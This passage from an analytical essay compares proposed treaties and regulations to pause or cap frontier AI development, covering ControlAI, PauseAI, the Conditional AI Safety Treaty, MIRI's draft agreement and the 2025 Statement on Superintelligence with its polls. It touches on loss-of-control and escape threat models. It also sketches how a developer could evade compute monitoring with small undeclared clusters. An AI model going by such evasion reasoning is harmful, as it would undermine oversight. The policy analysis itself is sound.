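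The plan also relies on national regulators with considerable independence from politicians. These would be hard to find in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and local officials have reasons to protect companies that bring growth. After China introduced its air-pollution plan in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect their industries until the central government sent its own inspectors. China may be more likely to accept outside inspection than independent regulators, since IAEA inspectors already work in its civil nuclear industry.

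By May 2025 ControlAI was asking lawmakers for something that a single country could enact. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators with power to issue three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP;
- a compute licence for data centres that run at more than 10^17 operations a second, roughly the speed of 100 leading chips from 2023;
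- an application licence for products that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability.

The first two figures are fairly consistent. A data centre just below 10^17 operations a second would need more than three years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator should know about any site capable of a large training run. A developer could still spread a run over many smaller sites.

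This was a much milder rule on compute than the one from 2023, because ControlAI now wanted to require a licence at ten times the level where the treaty text would have stopped development altogether. The absolute prohibitions were based on capabilities rather than compute. They covered superintelligence, escape from a system's assigned environment, AI that improves other AI, and any system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that it will not use its dangerous capabilities. The regulator could revoke licences, delete models and pursue criminal charges. ControlAI did not set an end date for the prohibitions or a condition for lifting them.

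ControlAI's campaign did best in Britain, where by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Miotti has not withdrawn the stricter proposal, and a version of *Taking control* dated 30 September 2025 still recommends a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty, signed by every UN member state, that would prohibit training general AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" unless their safety could be guaranteed. The Future of Life Institute had used the same phrase in its 2023 letter without defining it. PauseAI applied it to any system that met at least one of three criteria: more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer,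 would be exempt.

The compute figure is about half the outside estimates for GPT-4, so an exact copy of GPT-4 would count as more powerful than the original. The capability criterion doesn't need to be revised as algorithms improve, but applying it requires predicting what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Scholefield and colleagues note that PauseAI itself considers this hard to predict and perhaps hard to enforce. The criterion has also become much stricter with time, because models that run on a laptop now beat the GPT-4 of 2023 on many tests. A rule that would have affected a handful of companies in 2023 would now also affect university groups and small firms.

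An international agency modelled on the IAEA would approve deployments and, above a lower size limit, new training runs. PauseAI suggests a billion parameters as an example of that limit, which is smaller than OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Size is a poor guide to compute, however. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The same model trained on 9 trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10^22, or 450 times as much. The first run is below the danger threshold in Miotti and Wasil's treaty and the second is well above it, but PauseAI's limit would treat them alike.

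PauseAI's proposed pause would end when developers could guarantee safety and the technology was under strong democratic control. The group accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". Because it expects that training a potential superintelligence will eventually cost a few thousand dollars or less, it also suggests limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving computer hardware. These limits would affect far more than today's AI companies.

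PauseAI (2025) softened the opening of the proposal in February 2025. The headline demand became a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems", with no mention of GPT-4. Despite the word "temporary", the pause still had no end date and would last until people knew how to build such systems safely. A copy of the proposal that AI for Less Suffering recorded in April 2026 has a section called "Getting to a Treaty" and repeats the main argument for a global agreement, that no country or company will give up its competitive advantage for long if others do not.

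PauseAI has also campaigned for Google to keep its voluntary safety commitments, a much smaller goal than a treaty but one that is easier for politicians to support. In June 2025, its supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI's British branch making the same complaint.

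### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory proposed its treaty in a 2024 TIME article, which it shared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. The article argues against relying on alignment because alignment research has advanced much more slowly than AI itself, people disagree about which values a superintelligence should have, and one friendly AI would not necessarily stop unfriendly ones. PauseAI's supporters would agree with all this, but they differ from the Observatory on when to stop. The Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a proposal to pause AI once safety institutes determine that its risks, including loss of control, "have become unacceptable".

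Scholefield and colleagues worked out the details of the treaty in a March 2025 paper. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would choose a compute threshold and revise it, though the paper does not suggest a figure. Public testers would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. If the institutes decided a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure its developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it could work only if the United States and China joined.

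The paper contains two different standards for stopping a model. It says the institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause when they determine that the model does. Testers will often find nothing alarming but remain unsure. In that case, the developer would have to wait under the first standard but could continue under the second. Because testing is so immature, this could easily be the most common result, so negotiators would have to choose between the standards.

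They would also have to decide how far a pause extends. Scholefield and colleagues describe pausing development of the risky model, which would let competitors continue until their own models reached the same point. The announcement refers to pausing "AI", which suggests something broader. Neither text says what ends a pause, though presumably the institutes would lift it once they judged the risk acceptable.

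Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that a national safety institute may get the access it needs for testing only to models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. American officials would decide whether to stop American companies, and China would have to trust them. In early 2025 China had no official safety institute, only five organisations that performed similar functions between them. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the additional job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Because a government can easily change its institute's instructions, it can make a pause it doesn't want less likely.

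### An immediate cap or a pause after a test

| Proposal | Threshold | Body in charge | Exemptions | What would end the halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty text | Regulation from 10^21 FLOP, prohibition from 10^24 | An agency that states have yet to negotiate | None stated | Compelling evidence that the agency can build superintelligence safely |
| Miotti's policy paper | The same 10^24 FLOP cap, with regulation below it | MAGIC | MAGIC | Compelling evidence of safety |
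| *A Narrow Path* | Licences for large models | National regulators, later international institutions | Hand-written software, from the ban on AI improving AI | No condition in its summary; aims for at least 20 years |
| PauseAI | 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP or expected capabilities above GPT-4's | An agency like the IAEA | Narrow AI | Guaranteed safety and democratic control |
| Scholefield and colleagues | For safety institutes to set | Safety institutes, with states enforcing | None for an international laboratory | Not stated; presumably the institutes' approval |

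Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 2023 treaty text would forbid it. Inspectors would need to know how many chips the company has and how long it runs them, but nothing about the model. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let the company start even if the run is above the threshold. The institute would test the model during training, and the company would have to stop only if the results were bad enough. A cap will therefore block many harmless models, and testing may let a dangerous one through.

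Miotti thinks the second mistake could be fatal. The argument was originally about "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise precautions if tests find dangerous capabilities. The objection that these promises are voluntary does not apply to a treaty, but the rest of the argument does. Testers would need a complete list of dangerous capabilities and scenarios, which nobody has, and people regularly discover new capabilities long after a model's release. Tests can also find a danger only after the model exists, and no developer has a proven way to remove it then.

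Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti, who points out that if a model does badly on a test of a dangerous skill, it is probably safe in that respect, but doing well does not necessarily mean it is dangerous. A model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would like tests that could persuade politicians, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would take time, and the treaty does not say whether development would stop during it.

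The best argument for waiting is political. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond only to concrete harm, and a government that doubts the danger gives up less by signing a conditional treaty than by accepting a cap. Complying is harder later, when that government has to stop its most capable model just when it looks most valuable. Under a cap, governments make most of that sacrifice when they sign, which is probably why none has agreed to one.

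States would still need good tests to decide when to lift a cap. Miotti wants developers to prove that their systems are safe, and cites American nuclear regulators, who limit the additional cancer risk to people living near a reactor to 0.1%. For AI, one suggested criterion is that bypassing a model's safeguards should cost more than $100,000. But Miotti admits that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Until they do, states could impose a cap but would have no agreed way to end it. Under the conditional treaty, they would also have no reliable way to tell when a pause should begin.

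## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an immediate halt, as ControlAI and PauseAI do, but it has drafted the legal provisions in much more detail. It published two versions of its treaty in the autumn of 2025. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September book in which MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. In November, MIRI's technical governance team published a revised text (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

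The web draft and the November agreement each have 15 articles and share most of their wording. The web draft acknowledges that its drafters are "not policymakers" and "not well-versed in international law". Both present their numbers as guesses and leave a lot of detail to annexes not yet written.

### The prohibition and the definitions

Under Article I, states may not develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to, and must prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. Nobody knows which step would produce superintelligence, so states must also stop activities that "materially advance toward" it.

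Article II defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't safely test a system against that definition, so the draft requires the parties to presume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. A company could not defend itself by saying that it only wanted a better chatbot. In practice, the treaty's main prohibition depends on the training limits, which inspectors can measure.

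The definition of FLOP closes the loophole in the 2023 treaty text, which counted only 32-bit operations. MIRI counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. The definition of AI is less careful, covering any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues concede that it may need narrowing to exclude systems such as spellcheckers, but they kept it broad because a treaty limited to machine learning might push researchers towards other methods.

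### Who would be in charge

The web draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all the parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The November agreement replaces this with a much smaller council, run by the United States and China, and a technical body that answers to it.

| | Web draft | November agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others later |
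| Changing the training limits | Majority of the council | Technical body, unless either country vetoes it |
| Exemptions from the limits | Two thirds of the council | Technical body, unless either country vetoes it |
| Surprise inspections | Majority of the council | Both countries must agree |
| Amendments | All parties accept, or none rejects a council recommendation within 90 days | The council agrees |

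The exemptions are meant for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and they can permit training above the cap. Under the web draft, the director-general must consider the activity safe and ten of the fifteen council members must vote for it. The ten elected members could therefore approve an exemption even if all five permanent members objected, which the United States and China seem very unlikely to accept.

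The November agreement solves this problem by giving the two countries vetoes, but these would also let either country block a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in its own territory. Since the council acts by consensus, either could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues rely instead on permanent monitoring of declared sites, each country's own intelligence, and whistleblowers, to whom other parties would have to offer asylum. These methods might well reveal a hidden data centre, but inspectors would still need the host's consent to enter it.

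Other countries would have little say. The two council members could amend the agreement without a vote by anyone else, and a country that disliked the result could only withdraw.

### Training limits and chips

Both versions divide training runs into three tiers. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance and let the international body monitor it. Above 10^24 FLOP, the figure Miotti and Wasil chose in 2023, states must prohibit training.

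Scher and colleagues don't claim to know how much training compute makes an AI dangerous. They would prefer limits based on capabilities but, like PauseAI, think capabilities are hard to predict before training. They set the cap slightly below the compute used for near-frontier models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. As a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap dozens of large warships.

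The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these can be downloaded, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. But the treaty would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP.

To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. The rules apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would affect few hobbyists. Each state has 120 days to find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities. The owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. The state must update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction.

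Inspectors at the facilities could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training a model requires far more communication between them than running a finished one. New chips should be easier to track than old ones. Scher estimated in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that about three factories make the main processors for AI chips.

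Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. The draft's limit of 16 is therefore well below the size they are confident anyone can detect. They chose it because 16 chips would need about two years to reach the 10^24 cap, which they consider impractical for anyone trying to cheat.

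### A training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, somewhat more than OpenAI used for GPT-3. With 1,000 H100s, this would take about six days, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed. The run would use half the compute allowed under the treaty's cap and 50 times the reporting threshold. The company would have to use a declared facility because 1,000 chips is far above the cluster limit.

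Under Article IV of the web draft, the company's government sends the agency the training code and an estimate of the compute, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may start training. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, but the government can appeal against excessive delay. During training, the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities.

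The November agreement is much stricter. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it begins. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. A company in Brazil would need permission from two foreign governments, and an American company would have to show its training code to Chinese officials. The technical body would also share information about the run with both governments, whereas the agency in the web draft would keep that information confidential unless it found a violation.

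Both versions would forbid the company from using the same 5 × 10^23 FLOP to improve an existing model, because the limit for that is 10^23. This limit applies to post-training, which both versions define as any training run after the initial phase, so it might also cover the new model by accident. A company that used 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in the initial phase and 1.5 × 10^23 in a later run would break the rule, even though its total was well under the cap. This is probably a drafting mistake, since Scher and colleagues explain the lower limit as a restriction on models that predate the agreement.

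A company that wanted to avoid inspectors could use 16 H100s, which it is allowed to keep at an undeclared site. The run would take a year. It would be illegal, since the reporting rule applies wherever the chips are, but it might go unnoticed unless an employee talked. With the methods of 2025, the result would probably not be dangerous. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, after three years the same run could produce a model that would have taken 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2025. At Epoch AI's more recent best guess of tenfold, the figure would be 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

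### The ban on research

MIRI wants to restrict research as well as computing power mainly because, as algorithms improved, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues say that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor home computers and that it would be wrong to try.

The institute's researchers also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A discovery of that size could undermine the agreement with little warning, as could a completely different approach to AI that needed few specialised chips.

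The web draft restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that would make models more capable or more efficient. It also covers AI paradigms beyond machine learning, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. An international office would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to ban, and states could not fund, teach or publish banned research. The November agreement is narrower. It restricts algorithmic work that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed, and it explicitly permits research on applications such as drug discovery.

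The narrower wording is easier to defend politically, but it doesn't fit the argument for the ban, because steady progress can come from many small improvements. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition must cover all research that might make training more efficient. That is close to the web draft's rule, and it would affect a large part of computer science.

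Each state would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. International officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, monitor their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Under the web draft, they could also monitor researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many more know enough to contribute.

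Parts of the draft treaty have precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule. A less coercive precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. AI researchers who lost their jobs under a treaty might need something similar.

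Checking compliance with the research ban would be much harder than passing it into law. In his August 2025 talk, Scher called verification one of the plan's weak points, and the November paper acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. The ban would probably be most effective against companies and universities, which, unlike a secret government laboratory, depend on open hiring and publication.

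Critics also worry that tracking researchers and centralising chips would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept some of this risk but think the current path is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That reply should persuade readers who think someone could control a superintelligence, though MIRI thinks nobody is on track to do so.

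### States outside the agreement

Countries that refuse to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Parties to the treaty would also need authorisation to sell these countries any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology. The 28-nanometre standard dates from the early 2010s, so the controls would affect far more than AI.

Any party could take "Protective Actions" against a country if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These would normally begin with sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but could go as far as sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips, or military strikes on data centres. The acting state would have to publish its reasons, keep its actions proportionate and stop once the threat was gone. It would not need the council's permission, but the council would review the action afterwards.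 Under the November agreement, the United States or China could presumably veto criticism of its own strike.

Parties promise not to treat such strikes as aggression, but a country outside the agreement is not bound by that promise and might well regard an attack on its data centre as an act of war. The drafters invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack. They also cite the Stuxnet computer virus and the 2025 airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as precedents, but the fact that states have taken such actions does not show that they were lawful.

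Scher and colleagues chose to be explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because written conditions may limit abuse. The article also applies to parties that cheat. If the United States or China cheated, the last resort would be an attack on a nuclear power.

### Why the United States and China would lead

Neither the United States nor China is likely to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, they might gain a couple of years. But together they have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else, by offering access to monitored chips and threatening sanctions. A small council could also change the rules quickly.

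Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to its joining as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States.

MIRI's researchers concede that the plan would cost the United States its lead in AI, expose some secrets to inspectors and delay useful technology, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it. They describe one possible route, which starts with smaller steps such as a joint declaration and confidential exchanges of information and leads to limits later. The web version doesn't recommend smaller first steps, because its drafters think the situation is already out of hand.

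Delay also weakens the plan. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that the agreement would work if states adopted it immediately, but warned that technical progress could change this. If training efficiency triples each year, as they estimated, a training run at the cap can now achieve what took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP then. They also assumed that existing models were not good enough at AI research to advance superintelligence much. Developers have since relied on AI for a growing share of their research, so inspectors might need to monitor how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues expected such monitoring to be more invasive, and perhaps impossible.

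### Is a treaty the right remedy?

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used the book to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a risk well enough to act. They divided its argument into four claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, it would not share human goals, it would overpower human control, and the first failure would be final. Even if all four are true, a government deciding whether to sign a treaty also needs to establish that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that it must come now. Barrett and colleagues found that the book argues for these two further claims "far less fully". They also noted that it leaves aside what a country might do alone and whether different training methods could produce safer AI.

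They assessed the book and the web draft, and the November paper does more to fill the gap. Its case for acting now is fairly strong if one accepts the danger. Scher and colleagues share Miotti's distrust of tests. They add that chips are spreading, and that stopping the training of a dangerous model is easier than controlling everyone's use of it afterwards. Their case against other remedies is weaker. They reject licensing mainly because regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either, but a regulator can refuse to license a system without knowing how to make it safe.

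Barrett and colleagues also describe signing as potentially reversible, because a country could withdraw and resume development. The drafts make this very difficult. A withdrawing country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It would still be subject to Protective Actions afterwards. A government would therefore need to be very sure before it signed.

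### How the agreement would end

Both texts have unlimited duration and set no condition for lifting the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions in the November paper, outside the treaty's articles. Researchers might need a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. States might also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI. They write that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short, and that leaders can always shorten a long halt later.

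Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that countries will want to know how they could exit an agreement before they join it. Finke examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specified when its goals would count as achieved. Their exit terms mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early. For AI, the parties would have to agree on why they were limiting development as well as on the limits. A government worried about extinction and one worried about unemployment could sign the same cap and later disagree about whether it was still needed.

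The obvious conditions for lifting the cap all have problems. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge safety directly, but governments might not accept its verdict. If the parties waited for a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted the cap to stay could cause an accident.

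Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Finke wants the parties to be able to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, to give inspectors time to remove a departing country's chips.

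The two plans also differ in what happens when the parties disagree. MIRI's November agreement keeps the restrictions in place unless both the United States and China agree to relax them, so either country can maintain them if it still sees a danger. Finke's agreement can lapse after five years, so a country that wants to resume development may only have to refuse an extension. A government that fears extinction will probably prefer MIRI's rule, while one that fears its main rival could trap it in a permanent halt is more likely to sign Finke's.

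## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, is 30 words long. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, similar to the one in MIRI's 15-article draft treaty. The prohibition would be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and with "strong public buy-in". An accompanying paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and lists the signatories' concerns, which range from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

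### The signatories

The statement had more than 700 signatories at its launch, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. The latest count on the Future of Life Institute's website, from some time after March 2026, is 134,015, more than four times the 31,810 listed for the 2023 pause letter in *FLI Open Letters*. A parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō had supplied 5,000 of the names when the total stood at 71,390.

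The launch press release, republished in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), stresses the signatories' political diversity. Those from the American right included the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist. The Democrats included Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Don Beyer, a sitting congressman. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, the top US military officer under George W. Bush and Obama, former Irish president Mary Robinson, five Nobel laureates, the Pope's adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) also reports signatures from three members of the European Parliament and two current employees of OpenAI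 and Anthropic.

The White House was unsympathetic. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI, and that the administration's "AI czar", David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". (The Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

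### What would lift the prohibition

The statement does poorly on the clause test. It calls for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence but names no treaty, threshold, enforcing body or deadline. Journalists filled some of the gaps. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reported a call for an "international prohibition", though the word "international" isn't in the text. SiliconANGLE reported a call to suspend work on AGI, which would stop companies considerably earlier. The institute's own press release also set a lower threshold, defining superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks rather than "essentially all" of them.

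The statement is more definite about how the prohibition would end, a subject MIRI's treaty articles omit. But somebody would have to decide when the two conditions had been met.

Governments could measure scientific consensus by surveying researchers, if they could agree on whom to ask. Many of the people who know the most about frontier models work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban. A panel like the one behind the *International AI Safety Report* could review the evidence, but no government has given that panel the power to certify anything. "Broad" is also vague. If 80% of experts thought a project was safe and the other 20% expected it to kill everyone, some governments would call that a consensus and others would not.

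The consensus must also be that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, which is stricter than requiring that it *can* be. Experts might agree that a careful laboratory could do it and still doubt that the leading companies would be careful. Whether they would be is partly a judgement about managers and governments, on which computer scientists have no special expertise.

Public buy-in is even harder to define. The statement does not specify which public must agree, or whether a poll, referendum or parliamentary vote would count. If superintelligence could kill everyone, Indians and Nigerians have as much at stake as Americans, but an American president would probably look to American voters. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions.

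### What the polls measured

The institute released its own poll with the statement. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and added that many researchers thought such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

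In the headline result, 64% of respondents were "not bought in". According to Transformer, this combines 30% who thought superhuman AI should never be developed with 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16% were "bought in", meaning they wanted superhuman AI developed either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", including about 11% who were content with normal business processes, which the companies were arguably already following. Comparing 64% with 16% is fairer and still shows a four-to-one majority for the institute's position.

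Some of the support may be shallow. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute reported that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. But people rated each approach separately, and regulating AI "like software" was more popular than the pause, even though governments regulate most software lightly. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

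Later polls show that responses depend heavily on the alternative offered. The institute asked likely voters about the prohibition again in February 2026, for *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which the AI Policy Institute, a polling and research group, had people choose between policies.

| Poll | Question | For | Against |
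| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bryson Gillette, 2,000 adults | Develop superhuman AI never, or only once confirmed safe? | 64% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support? | 69% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | Build no smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control? | 82% | 8% |
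| AI Policy Institute | Temporarily ban systems more powerful than today's, rather than have no regulation? | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, rather than mandatory safety standards? | 21% | 66% |

The ban in the last two rows is broader than the statement's, since it would stop the next ordinary model as well as superintelligence. Even so, the results suggest that most Americans accept the statement's principle but would choose safety standards over a halt to AI progress now. The polls surveyed only Americans, so they don't measure opinion in China or Europe.

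The first poll also hints that public buy-in might largely follow from scientific consensus, provided people believed the scientists. A consensus might satisfy the 34% who were waiting for confirmation. Together with those already bought in, they would make up half the public, and another 16% had ambiguous views. However, one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

### Is it a ban?

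The most persistent critic was Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate recorded by Shapira, Ball argued that a ban would require a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any such definition would also cover things people want. He imagined an AI that had largely solved mathematics, was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, and sped up AI research without threatening anybody. He expected such a system by about 2030. AI has already made substantial progress towards that description, so lawmakers could soon have to decide whether the ban covers it.

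Tegmark replied that the law would not have to define superintelligence. Companies would have to convince independent experts that a powerful system met safety standards, for instance that it would not help terrorists make biological weapons and that its developer could control it. Drug companies already have to do something similar. Tegmark cited thalidomide, saying it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. In fact, the American regulator never approved the drug for sale, and nearly all of the roughly 10,000 affected children were born elsewhere, which supports Tegmark's argument better than the version given in the debate.

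Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark did not really dispute it. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed the statement, has likewise said that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. People who signed because of the word "prohibition" might have expected a ban. In practice, licensing may have the same effect as a ban for as long as no company can meet the standard. But it raises the definition problem again, because a licensing law has to specify which systems need a licence. Tegmark's answer was any system that "plausible experts" think could cause harm, so a lot would depend on which experts were chosen.

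Ball also doubted that a regulator could test such general systems. Aviation authorities approve specific claims, such as those about a turbine blade's chemistry, and nobody has a comparable list of claims to test for AI. An agency with broad enough powers might block useful models because they threatened jobs. This fear seems reasonable, but Ball conceded that lawsuits could not remedy extinction or a disaster that costs more than any company owns.

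Ball objected more to the condition for lifting the ban than to the ban itself. He argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe, and that whoever was permitted to do this would have a monopoly. ControlAI faced the same difficulty with its proposed consortium. Ball said he would not have objected to a statement opposing superintelligence forever. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had assumed that "until proven safe" was a compromise meant to appeal to people like Ball.

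Ball argued that without worldwide coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that the coordination needed to prevent this could itself be dangerous. Tristan Harris, who runs a non-profit critical of the technology industry, replied that China's President Xi had personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Harris's account overstates the 2024 agreement, in which the two leaders said only that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also gave up little, whereas each government would see a halt to superintelligence as a real sacrifice.

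The organisers respond to concerns about lost benefits by arguing that controllable AI tools, built for particular problems in health, energy or education, can deliver most of what people want. This is convincing for many medical uses, but less so for the system Ball described, whose value comes from being better than people at almost everything.

### Why the statement is so short

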